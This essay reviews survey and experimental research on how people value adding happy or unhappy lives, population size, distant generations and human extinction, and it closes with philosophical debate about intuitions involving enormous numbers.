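Many philosophers regard it as intuitive that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. They call this the intuition of neutrality. Together with the claim that adding a miserable person is bad, it forms the Asymmetry. If people really think this way, they would see the 10¹⁶ good lives that might follow if humanity survives on Earth as no reason to favor survival, but would count any miserable lives against it.

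In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 for no difference. The average rating was 5.06 for adding a person at +100 and 3.08 for adding a person at −100. The first is 1.06 above 4 and the second is 0.92 below it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

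Study 2b repeated the question with 369 different people, who each saw either an empty world or a world of ten billion neutral lives. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. Adding an unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14 respectively. Fewer than 2 per cent of participants said that the question made no sense or that they didn't know the answer.

Neither of the simple views fits the scores for the crowded world well. On the total view, the new person adds just as much value there as in the empty world. On the average view, the new person makes almost no difference, because 100 points of welfare spread over ten billion people raises the average by only a hundred-millionth of a point. Participants rated the improvement from adding a happy person at a little under half of what they gave in the empty world. They may have felt that a happy life is good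 in any world, but given it a somewhat lower score because this one was already full.

Strangely, suffering counted for more than happiness in Studies 1a to 1c but not here. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a whole population differently from a change to one, and the two sets of answers don't strictly contradict each other. Bruers's point about the wording offers a simpler explanation, since on his account people weighed happiness and suffering equally all along. A seven-point scale is also coarse, so someone who thought that suffering mattered 1.5 times as much could still reasonably choose "slightly better" for one person and "slightly worse" for the other.

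In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, the economist Dean Spears (2019) asked about a more familiar situation, in which a happy couple with two children is deciding whether to have a third. Participants said whether each of seven facts should count morally for having the child, against it or not at all. The facts included that the child would have an especially good life, that the child would have an especially bad life and that the child would be good at sports. Nearly three-quarters of participants said that the good life counted in favour and the bad life against. Only about 15 per cent gave answers that matched the Asymmetry.

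More participants said the good life was irrelevant when Spears asked about it first than when he asked about the bad life first. Most of this difference came from people who did badly on three maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They may have noticed the parallel between the two only when he asked about the bad life first.

In another experiment, each participant learned that the child's life would reach a particular step on a ladder from 0 to 10. The higher the step, the more people counted the child's life as a reason to have the child, even between fairly good and very good lives. The share who counted it as a reason against fell more steeply from step to step than the share in favor rose, so bad lives still had more influence. Spears also checked whether people were really thinking about the parents. Telling them that everyone except the child would be equally well off either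 way made no difference.

### Ten times as many people

Someone can approve of adding one happy child without wanting billions more. In Spears's survey, *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017), participants ranked populations of "10 billion" and "many more" people whose lives were bad, good or excellent. Caviola and colleagues report that 46 per cent preferred the larger population when the lives were excellent, but only 35 per cent did when they were good. When the lives were bad, 69 per cent preferred the smaller population. Only 12 per cent were indifferent to size in all three cases, as the average view requires. However, "many more" is vague, and some participants' comments showed that they were worried about overpopulation.

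Study 3a used exact numbers and was designed to rule out that worry. Its 789 participants compared civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets available and no overpopulation, pollution or scarce resources. In every pair, one civilisation had ten times as many people as the other at any one time, and everyone in both was equally happy or equally unhappy. Participants rated which they would prefer to come into existence, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). All participants then rated the same pairs again, this time imagining that everyone's life was exactly neutral.

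| Lives in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| Happy minus neutral | +0.47 | +0.35 | +0.23 |
| Unhappy minus neutral | −1.61 | −1.42 | −1.16 |

Someone who holds the total view should strongly prefer the larger happy civilisation every time. If anything, the preference should grow as the difference between the two civilisations rises from 9,000 people to nine billion, but the ratings for happy civilisations fell.

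A logarithmic sense of number can't explain why the ratings fall from 5.12 to 3.71. If people judged each pair by how many times larger one population is than the other, they would give every pair the same rating, because every pair differs by a factor of ten.

Saturation does better. If each extra person adds less value than the last, as on the flattening curve g(n) described earlier, the preference for the larger civilisation should fade as both civilisations grow. But it should fade only as far as 4, which means indifference, because on this view more happy people may add almost nothing but never make things worse.

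The last rating was 3.71, slightly but significantly below 4. At least some participants must have thought that nine billion extra happy people would be a bad thing. The obvious reason is crowding, which several mentioned as a worry in their comments, despite the extra planets. The ratings for neutral lives support this explanation. They fell almost as far as the ratings for happy lives and also ended below 4, so people seem to have objected to very large civilisations whatever the lives in them were like.

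Participants also said how large the civilisation should ideally be. If its people were happy, the median answer was 1.5 million, while Earth already has more than five thousand times as many. This may not mean that participants wanted few humans to exist, because the instructions didn't say whether others lived elsewhere, and some participants may have pictured one pleasant country among many. If its people were unhappy, the median was 100, though one might have expected zero. Perhaps participants wanted humanity to continue even in misery, or perhaps they thought that a civilisation needs at least some people.

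Participants also disagreed widely around the average of 3.71. The standard deviation was 1.99, almost exactly what an even spread of ratings across all seven points would give. Some participants strongly preferred ten billion happy people, while others strongly preferred one billion. The ratings weren't random, however, since random answers would average 4 at every size.

Caviola and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive to the number of unhappy people than to the number of happy people, and increasingly so as populations grow. The first part holds up well. Making the lives unhappy moved the ratings much further from the neutral row than making them happy did, at every size. But the growth may come from the dislike of large civilisations. Someone who dislikes them will turn against the larger happy civilisation as the numbers rise, and will turn even more strongly against the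 larger unhappy one. Subtracting the neutral ratings, as in the bottom two rows of the table, roughly removes this dislike. The effect of unhappiness then shrinks with size, from 1.61 points to 1.16, and the effect of happiness shrinks from 0.47 to 0.23. (The subtraction is only approximate, partly because ratings of unhappy civilisations were already near the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall.)

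The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that representative governments would put preventing huge miserable populations ahead of creating huge happy ones. It expects this difference to persist, and plausibly to grow, at astronomical scales, though it acknowledges that nobody has asked people about populations that large. The ratings support giving suffering priority in populations of up to ten billion. They don't give much reason to expect the priority to grow beyond that, because the trend that seems to suggest growth also appears in the ratings of neutral lives.

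A future with ten billion people alive at a time for a million years would match the most modest of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios. On average, participants slightly preferred a future with a tenth as many people.

### Trading happiness for numbers

In Study 3c, 461 participants compared two civilisations that differed in both size and happiness. The smaller civilisation always had 1,000 people at +100, a total welfare of 100,000. People in the larger one were less happy. The researchers told half of the participants to follow their first gut reaction and the other half to think long and hard. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the smaller, happier civilisation was definitely better) to 7 (the larger one was definitely better).

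| Larger civilisation | Total welfare | Compared with the smaller civilisation | Quick rating | Reflective rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 9 million | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 7 million | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 5 million | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 50 million | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 50 billion | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

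The last three rows differ only in the number of people. Total welfare rises ten-thousandfold across these rows, but the average rating rises by only 0.20 points for quick answers and 0.27 for reflective ones. Reducing happiness from +90 to +50 lowers the quick rating by 2.08 points. The same participants rated all five pairs, so they had the chance to notice the difference between 100,000 people and a billion.

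The average view would explain why the number of people made so little difference, but it can't explain the first row. Participants preferred 100,000 people at +90 to 1,000 people at +100, even though the average was lower. They were willing to give up a little average happiness for more people.

We can estimate how much by supposing that a civilisation's value is its average welfare multiplied by nᵉ, where n is the number of people and e is the scope elasticity. Across both groups, participants were about indifferent between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 people at +70. A hundredfold increase in population therefore made up for multiplying average welfare by 0.7, so

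100ᵉ = 100 ÷ 70, which gives e ≈ 0.08.

This tiny elasticity correctly predicts which civilisation participants preferred when the larger one had 100,000 people at +90, 100,000 at +50 or a million at +50, but it fails for a billion at +50. A billion is a million times as many as 1,000, so the formula multiplies the value of the larger civilisation by about 2.9. That makes it worth about 146, compared with 100 for the smaller one, so the formula predicts that participants would prefer it. On average they did not, even after reflection. An elasticity of 0.08 is smaller than nearly all of those from the payment surveys, yet it still overstates how much participants cared about the increase from a million to a billion people.

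Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may set a minimum for average welfare, somewhere above +50, and not accept a larger population as compensation for anything lower. That would be a demanding standard, since +50 is halfway from neutral to the greatest bliss imaginable. The crowding explanation from Study 3a may also apply, as a billion people might seem too many to someone who would prefer a civilisation of 1.5 million.

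With unhappy populations, participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with a larger population whose members each suffered less. As the larger population grew from 100,000 to a billion people at −50, ratings moved toward the smaller population by 0.68 points for quick answers and 1.03 for reflective ones, more than three times as far as for happy populations. This fits the finding that people care more about the number who suffer than the number who are happy. But a dislike of large populations would shift ratings the same way, and Study 3c had no neutral populations to test for that.

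The Repugnant Conclusion involves lives barely above zero, so none of these choices matches it exactly. But if people on average won't trade 1,000 lives at +100 for a billion at +50, they would presumably also refuse to trade them for any number of lives at +1.

### Could participants do the sums?

Comparing totals requires people to multiply, and Study 3b suggests that many don't. Its 825 participants compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 people at +40, or the same population sizes at −60 and −40. The totals are equal within each pair, at +240,000 or −240,000. Participants clearly preferred the civilisation with the better average, just as strongly when the populations were in the millions or billions.

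Afterwards, the researchers asked about the totals and averages. Eighty per cent of participants correctly said which civilisation had the higher average, but only 47 per cent recognised that the totals were equal. When asked to calculate the total for the first civilisation, 35 per cent got it right for happiness and 26 per cent for unhappiness. More than a third gave the totals as 60 and 40, which were the welfare levels in the question.

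The Unjournal's second evaluator, who is anonymous, wonders whether such answers express moral intuitions or are closer to random behaviour from people forced into a utilitarian framework. Random behaviour seems unlikely, because the preferences were strong and were the same among participants who answered all the questions about totals and averages correctly. But someone who knows that the totals are equal can sensibly use the average to choose between them. These participants' answers therefore don't show what they would do in Study 3c, where the totals differed by a factor of up to 500,000 and participants had to work them out.

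A total is also hard to judge, even after it has been calculated. A welfare level of +90 is obviously good because the scale stops at 100, but there is nothing to compare a total of 50 billion with. The refugee study suggested a similar preference for proportions. In another experiment that Caviola and colleagues describe, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900.

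Participants may even have treated the question about a population as a question about a single life. The percentages in Studies 1a and 1c were almost the same for populations as for individuals, as we would expect if people imagined the mixture of happiness and suffering as one person's experience. The number of people would then have no effect on their judgments. This would also help explain why, in a further experiment, participants tended to prefer a miserable population when slightly less miserable people were added to it.

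The scale confused many people. In Study 3c, 159 of the 622 people recruited got the meaning of 0 wrong, and 96 of them thought it meant extremely unhappy. On that reading, +50 would be roughly neutral, and refusing to trade 1,000 blissful lives for a billion lives at +50 would be reasonable. The researchers excluded these participants, and the overall pattern was the same with or without them. Some of those who remained may still have thought of 50 out of 100 as a mediocre mark.

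The second evaluator also objects to the exclusions. Most of the experiments required participants to accept the assumptions before continuing. This ensured that they answered the intended question, but it removed people who may have had good reasons to reject the assumptions. In Study 3a, 38 participants said afterwards that they had not assumed away overpopulation and scarce resources, and the researchers dropped them too. Others may have had the same doubts without saying so.

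All nine experiments used Americans recruited online, who received less than fifty cents each. Even within this group, answers varied with politics and sex. In Study 1a, women wanted 78 per cent of people or time to be happy, compared with 72 per cent for men. Liberals wanted a higher percentage than conservatives. Differences between countries could easily be larger. The second evaluator recommends repeating Study 2a around the world to see whether people's views about adding a neutral life depend on local living conditions. Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none. For now, the best evidence on how people compare populations comes from a few thousand people in one rich country.

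## How much do people value distant generations and the survival of humanity?

The last set of experiments didn't specify when the civilisations existed. Real future people will live after us, and most of them will exist only if humanity survives long enough. Someone who cares about both the size and the happiness of a population could still give its members little weight because they will live centuries from now. They could also think it isn't especially bad if those people never exist.

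### Lives now against lives later

For *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney telephoned about 3,000 American households. In one version of their question, the government could afford only one of two programmes to prevent deaths from pollution. Programme A would save 100 lives this year, and Programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. People who chose A were then offered a version of B that saved more lives, and people who chose B were offered one that saved fewer. Other groups were asked about delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

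The table gives the median respondent's answer for each delay. The discount rate is the percentage by which the weight given to a life would have to fall each year to produce that answer.

| Delay | Later lives worth one life now | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

Many respondents paid attention to the numbers. The more lives Programme B saved later for each life Programme A saved now, the fewer people chose A, even though different people heard different numbers. But a large group seems to have put the present first almost regardless of how many more lives B would save. Forty-seven per cent preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 7,000 a century from now, and 38 per cent preferred saving 100 now to saving 4,000 in 25 years. About one person in ten chose the later programme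 even when it saved fewer lives.

The reasons people gave make it harder to interpret the results as a judgment about the value of future lives. In the Washington part of the survey, 31 per cent of those who always chose the present said better technology would save people in the future anyway, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. These people may have thought that a life in 2090 matters as much as one today, but that a programme to save lives in 2090 was less likely to be needed or to work. Another 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which sounds more like a real preference for the present.

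Respondents may also have applied their habit of discounting money to lives. Over five years, they discounted lives at about 17 per cent a year and lottery winnings at 20 per cent, and people who were impatient for money tended to be impatient about lives too. Cropper and colleagues find the similarity comforting, because the US Office of Management and Budget had argued for years that future lives should be discounted at the same rate as costs. But one good reason to discount money is that a dollar can be invested and grow, and this doesn't apply to lives. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, argue that regulators who discount properly are only ever discounting money, and that what we owe to future generations is a separate question. They also recount Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling's objection that, at 5 per cent a year, a billion deaths in 500 years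 count for less than one death today.

The survey doesn't support a constant rate like that, since the rate fell from 17 to 4 per cent as the delay grew. Cropper and colleagues also fitted a curve on which the number of later lives worth one life now is roughly the delay in years raised to the power 0.8. For delays of more than 25 years, this curve matched the answers better than a rate that falls in a straight line. For a delay of 1,000 years, the curve makes one life now worth about 250 later lives, whereas a constant 3.8 per cent makes it worth about 3 × 10¹⁶, more than all the lives in Bostrom's estimate for the Earth.

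For the future as a whole, however, the two curves give similar results. Suppose ten billion people live in each century for a million years, as in the most modest of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios. On the fitted curve, those 10¹⁴ lives together count for about as much as seven or eight billion lives today. With the constant rate, they count for under three billion. An AI that took either curve literally would conclude that all future people together matter no more than the people alive now. But respondents were answering a question about pollution over the next century, not judging the value of all future lives.

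### The same choice, with grandchildren

People look much less biased towards the present when the question mentions generations instead of years. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes an American study by Frederick (2003) in which voters and students chose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. The first saved all 300 in "your generation", while the second saved 100 each in your generation, your children's and your grandchildren's. Eighty per cent chose the second. In many of the other formats Frederick tried, people also showed no preference for the current generation.

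An even split is attractive for reasons unrelated to time. A person who would send one lifeboat to each of three towns, rather than all three to the nearest, may just be trying to be fair. Graham and colleagues worried about this when they put similar questions to a large random sample of British adults. In their first version, every policy saved six million lives, and the equal split was again the most popular. They then replaced it with a policy that saved more lives in each successive generation.

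| Policy | Lives saved (your generation, your children's, your grandchildren's) | Chosen in version 1 | Chosen in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 million, 2 million, 1 million | 13% | 23% |
| B | none, 3 million, 3 million | 26% | 22% |
| C, version 1 | 2 million, 2 million, 2 million | 54% | not offered |
| C, version 2 | 1 million, 2 million, 3 million | not offered | 51% |

The second version gives the cleaner test, because Policies A and C both save some lives in every generation and differ only in which generation has the most lives saved. More than twice as many people chose the policy that favoured their grandchildren's generation as chose the other.

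This is very hard to reconcile with the American telephone survey. If we assume that generations are 25 years apart, the survey's median weights make a life in the children's generation worth a sixth of a present life, and a life in the grandchildren's generation worth an eleventh. Policy A is then worth 3.4 million present lives and the second version of Policy C only 1.6 million, so someone with those weights should have chosen A without hesitation.

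Wording probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys, but it may not explain all of it, because they were conducted more than twenty years apart in different countries. "Your grandchildren's generation" makes people think of particular children, while "25 years from now" makes them think of a date and perhaps of improvements in medicine. In the British survey, people who had never had responsibility for a child were more likely to choose Policy A than those who had raised children in the past. The preference for later generations was also weaker when the policies prevented floods instead of deaths, with 32 per cent choosing A and 40 per cent choosing C.

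People may care about their grandchildren without caring about generations much further off. A question about three generations covers less than a century, so we can't infer from the answers whether people would feel the same about the thirtieth generation.

### How many generations count

In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) asked roughly 500 Americans to place the present generation and each of the next 50 inside or outside a set of circles of moral concern. Each generation lasted 25 years. The researchers recorded the generation at which a person's concern fell to zero and stayed there. The average was 28 generations, or about 700 years. The same people said we should have an average of 17 generations in mind when making collective decisions, and 16 for legislation.

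The spread of the answers suggests that the average of 28 generations, or about 700 years, does not describe the typical American's concern well. The standard deviation was 21, compared with the roughly 14 expected if answers had been spread evenly from 0 to 50. A standard deviation that large is possible only if many people gave answers near one end or the other. Many participants apparently lost concern within a few generations, while many others kept it for nearly the whole 1,250 years.

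The average also depends on where the researchers ended the scale. Someone who cares about all future generations equally could score no more than 50. A scale with 500 generations would have given a much higher average, even if everyone's views were the same. We therefore can't tell from the study how far concern extends among people at the top of the scale, whose answers could raise the average most, and it would be a mistake for an AI developer to treat 700 years as the public's limit.

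Even people who include a distant generation may not give it much weight, since someone can count the fortieth generation as a matter of concern while placing it in the outermost circle. Other work suggests that the weight is often low. In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) found across five studies with 1,652 participants that people were biased towards the present in the moral standing they gave future generations. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports 15 studies in which future generations received less concern than groups alive today, including groups people tend to regard as outsiders.

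People also underestimate each other's concern for future generations. A second sample of about 500 Americans guessed that others' concern would run out after 21 generations on average, seven fewer than the first sample reported. They guessed 13 generations for both kinds of decision. Asking people what society values would therefore give a shorter horizon than asking them what they value themselves.

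### Parfit's three outcomes

All these questions assume that the later generations will exist. Derek Parfit dropped this assumption by asking readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which is greater, the difference between the first and second outcomes or the difference between the second and third.

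The comparison is useful because counting deaths and counting lost future lives give different answers about which step is worse. With eight billion people alive, going from peace to a war that kills 99 per cent of them means 7.92 billion deaths, and going from there to extinction means only another 80 million. Judged by deaths alone, the first step is about a hundred times worse. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody to do so. If humanity would otherwise have had 10¹⁴ more lives, and those lives count as much as ours, the second step is more than ten thousand times worse than the first. Parfit expected most people to say that the first step is worse, and thought they would be wrong.

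Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", since peace has pleasant associations, and left out the cause of the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. The first step now adds 6.4 billion deaths and the second 1.6 billion, so the first is still the greater loss judged by deaths alone, but only by four to one.

The researchers asked some participants the plain question. A second group answered about zebras instead of humans, and a third about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed no one. A fourth group read a reminder about long-term consequences, and a fifth read that survival would lead to a very long and wonderful future. The table shows how many people thought the step to extinction was the worse one, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

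| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The pattern held up well in a US sample of 855 people, except that the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant. It also remains when participants who gave an unexpected ranking are included. In the full British sample, the shares are 19 per cent for the plain question, 39 per cent for the reminder and 67 per cent for the wonderful future.

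Schubert and colleagues included the zebra and sterilisation scenarios because they suspected that people's feelings for the victims distracted them from the future. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. Most people care much less about an individual zebra than an individual human, so the deaths of 80 per cent of zebras seem less bad compared with the loss of the species. A participant could weigh both the deaths and the loss of the species carefully and still answer differently about zebras and humans.

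Sterilisation is a better test because humanity still goes extinct but nobody is killed. If horror at the deaths were the main reason people overlooked the lost future, most should have switched once nobody died. Slightly more than half did not, even in Britain. Perhaps they were thinking of the billions of people who would never be able to have a child, which is also an immediate harm and falls mostly on the first step.

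The last column gives the answers of 71 people recruited through effective altruism newsletters and online groups, all of whom named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Their answers show that the question measures something related to people's real-life behavior. But they aren't evidence that this group understands the issue better than the public does, because people who don't think extinction is uniquely bad are unlikely to choose that cause.

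### Extinction as one problem among others

People can find the first step worse and still be concerned about the second. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each sample, between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and about a quarter said it would be neither. Participants' strongest reasons for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died.

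They didn't think the danger was remote, either. The median American in the first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent, though the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Ninety-two per cent of the Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

Coleman and colleagues then asked how high the chance of extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. Most people named a figure higher than their own estimate of the risk (71 per cent of the American sample and 64 per cent of the Chinese sample).

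These thresholds look startlingly high, since a 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths, even without counting future generations. But they are a poor measure of how much people value survival, because sensible priorities depend on how much we can reduce a risk as well as on its size. It might be well worth halving a one-in-a-thousand risk if that were cheap, but there is no point spending money on a 40 per cent risk that nobody can reduce. Participants who set a threshold of 30 per cent may have doubted that more money would help much. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about this in detail.

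The answers also conflict with each other. In the same American survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general", but 71 per cent gave figures implying that the risk was too low for that. At least 34 per cent of participants must therefore have done both.

Support fell further when people saw extinction alongside other problems. The 2024 survey asked people to rank eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Despite this low average, people disagreed widely about extinction. Its rankings varied more than those of any other issue, and more than they would have if people had spread their answers evenly from first to eighth, so quite a few participants must have put it at or near the top and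 many others at or near the bottom.

In an earlier survey, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether funding work against extinction was more or less important than funding other areas of government, such as education and healthcare. The average was 5.43 on a scale where 4 meant equally important and 7 meant much more important. Across the surveys, people put extinction above healthcare when they consider it by itself or against government spending in general, but well below healthcare when they have to rank specific problems against each other. The ranking is closer to the choices governments face, but it may understate people's concern, because a problem such as homelessness is visible every day and extinction isn't. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues got people to lower the threshold they demanded, but the priority they gave to extinction stayed the same.

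### Did the prompts correct an oversight or supply a premise?

A developer studying how much the public values humanity's future could report that 23, 50 or 77 per cent of British people think extinction is uniquely bad. Which figure is right depends on how the extra sentences affected the people who read them.

Schubert and colleagues think that people asked the plain question often neglect the long-term consequences, and that the reminder corrects this. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, as we would expect if the other answer came from haste. If they are right, we should trust the 50 per cent more than the 23 per cent, because the people who were reminded considered something that the others often left out.

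But the reminder did more than draw attention to the future. It asked participants to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, with those last words in bold, and a polite participant could reasonably take this as a hint about what the researchers thought important. It also said that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its people. Someone who had already thought about the future, but expected the survivors to starve, would have seen little difference between the two catastrophes, and the reminder would have given them a new reason to see a large one.

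Researchers could separate these effects by giving another group an equally earnest reminder about the victims, which Schubert and colleagues did not do. If the reminder of the future works by correcting neglect, a reminder of the deaths should do very little, because people who get the question without a reminder are already thinking about them. If it works mainly by suggestion, the second reminder should push people about as strongly in the opposite direction. Asking participants whether they expected the survivors to recover would also help.

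Other ways of raising concern for the future are even harder to treat as neutral corrections. *Cultivating Multigenerational Moral Expansion* reports three studies, with 8,775 participants in total, in which people became more concerned about future generations after a philosophical exercise about the harm we might do to them. Playing the leader of a committee that protects future generations had a similar effect. Playing this role may help people notice something they used to miss, but it also gives them practice in making only one side of the case.

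The description of a wonderful future added the premise that humanity would reach a world without war, crime or depression even after losing 80 per cent of its people. The 77 per cent who chose the step to extinction after reading it were answering a different question from the 23 per cent, and both groups could be right. Americans in the earlier survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present (4.48 on a seven-point scale) and were close to neutral (4.45) on whether a new happy person makes the world better. The better someone expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. So a person with average expectations could have the long term in mind and still not think that losing it was the worst part of the catastrophe.

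Most people seem to think that extinction would be uniquely bad *if* the future would otherwise be excellent. An AI developer should therefore keep that condition when using this finding. A system that ignored it could cite these people's views in favour of preserving any future, including one that they would find mediocre or miserable.

I don't think forgetfulness and misinformation explain everybody's answers, because 23 per cent of the British participants still chose the first step after reading about the wonderful future.

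They had just read that humanity would recover and flourish, so they can't have overlooked it. Some may have been careless, but others probably think that killing 6.4 billion people is worse than preventing any number of happy people from ever existing. Many philosophers hold a similar view, and reminding people about the future wouldn't show that it's mistaken.

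## Can intuitions about enormous numbers count as evidence?

The claim that killing 6.4 billion people is worse than preventing *any* number of happy lives covers numbers too large for anyone to picture. Large number scepticism is the view that we should discount intuitions about such cases because we cannot grasp the numbers.

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, examines this view with an example. One person suffers two years of excruciating torture. Each of a great many other people has a mildly annoying hangnail for one minute. Many people feel sure that the torture is worse however many hangnails there are. The Repugnant Conclusion has a similar structure, comparing a huge number of barely good lives with a smaller number of excellent ones, and Pummer thinks most of his argument applies to both cases.

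He states the sceptic's argument roughly as follows:

1. We cannot imagine very large numbers in the way this case requires.
2. We can have reliable intuitions about the case only if we can imagine the numbers in that way.
3. So we cannot have reliable intuitions about the case.

By a reliable intuition, Pummer means one that gives the person who has it a reason to believe it.

Anyone can do the arithmetic to work out that a year contains about 525,000 minutes, and this is consistent with the first premise. But to weigh the hangnails against the torture by intuition, people also need a feel for how much annoyance the hangnails add up to. It would probably take billions of years of annoyance to outweigh the torture, if any amount could. Someone who tries to imagine that much may manage only a few hundred years of it, and the torture will then seem worse by comparison than it should.

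Sceptics can still accept many judgments about big numbers. We can know that seven billion hangnails are worse than 100,000 without picturing either number, because more pains are worse when other things are equal. In the torture case other things aren't equal, since one side has far more pains and the other has a far more intense one.

### Why sceptics distrust these intuitions

In *Weighing Lives*, Broome (2004) compares moral intuition to the skill of early bridge builders, who could judge a log by eye because they had handled wood and stone for years. The cables of a suspension bridge look far too thin to hold it up, so engineers had to learn to calculate. Similarly, we formed our moral intuitions among the few people we deal with in ordinary life. When a question involves tens of billions of people, Broome says, we have to rely on theory.

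His version starts from a claim about psychology but relies mostly on theory, and experience with small groups fits more than one theory. If average welfare stays fixed, the total view and the flattening formula g(n) described earlier give values that differ by at most a tenth of one per cent for any population up to a billion. At 10¹⁸ people, the total view gives a value about a million times higher. Nobody's dealings with family and neighbours could show which is right, so we have to choose by which general principles seem compelling, and that is partly a matter of intuition too. Broome acknowledges that nothing exposes a mistaken moral theory the way a collapse exposes a badly designed bridge. He concludes that we should develop our theories with great care, but the lack of such a test also seems a reason not to be very confident in them.

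Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, relies much more on psychology. He suspects that people compare two worlds partly by asking which they would prefer to live in, which leaves out how many others get to live. He also thinks they underestimate what small amounts add up to. If someone could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick. Huemer expects most people to guess less than a hundred feet. He also cites an experiment in which people were more willing to wear seatbelts when told the lifetime risk of injury instead of the risk per trip.

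The questions about paper and seatbelts have answers that anyone can calculate. The claim that people make the same mistake about barely good lives assumes that the value of those lives adds up, which opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion deny. But Huemer has another argument that doesn't assume this. He thinks our feelings about a world depend strongly on how well its people live, but hardly at all on how many there are once the number is large. If so, we would have the same feelings whether or not the number mattered, so those feelings aren't evidence for either view, even if they happen to be right.

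This gives people a reason to set the intuition aside but not to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which Huemer defends with separate arguments. *Against Large Number Scepticism* (Mogensen 2022) responds to Huemer and Broome, and to Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton, whose scepticism draws more directly on experimental findings.

Pummer also lists Alastair Norcross as a sceptic, but Huemer recounts an argument of his that doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine. If one death is worse than any number of mild headaches, it is presumably also worse than any amount of inconvenience. We should then lower speed limits drastically, since this would save at least some lives and only make journeys slower. Hardly anyone supports that, so most people's intuition about headaches conflicts with the speed limits they accept.

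There is a similar dispute about a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment at a television station has fallen on a man called Jones, who is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people would rescue Jones no matter how many viewers were watching. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mogensen for the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects that people die building stadiums, and hardly anyone thinks this rules out holding the World Cup.

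Mogensen explains a reply developed by Johann Frick. Nobody knows in advance which builder will die, so each faces only a small risk and has only a weak claim against the project, whereas Jones is certain to suffer. Wiblin answers that, by that reasoning, the same project would become wrong if someone invented a way to predict who would die. Mogensen feels the intuition about Jones strongly but isn't sure he accepts it, largely because it is hard to apply to cases involving risk. That difficulty would be a reason for doubt even if people could picture half a billion viewers perfectly.

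### Does steady confidence show anything?

Pummer grants, for the sake of argument, that we cannot imagine very large numbers. He asks how the hangnails would seem to us if we could. He argues that if we have good reason to think they would still seem less bad than the torture, we already have some reason to believe they are less bad.

Pummer starts with amounts that people can imagine. He asks whether two years of torture is worse than 4 years' worth of hangnails, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years' worth. The last amount is about 67 million pains, but one can picture it as 128 people who each have a hangnail for a year. Pummer thinks that spreading the pains out, so that each person has only one, would surely not make them worse.

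He then extrapolates:

1. Suppose that some number of hangnails would seem worse than the torture to us if we could imagine it. Our confidence that the torture is worse should then fall as the imagined number rises.
2. Our confidence does not fall.
3. So, if we could imagine any number of hangnails, none would seem worse than the torture.

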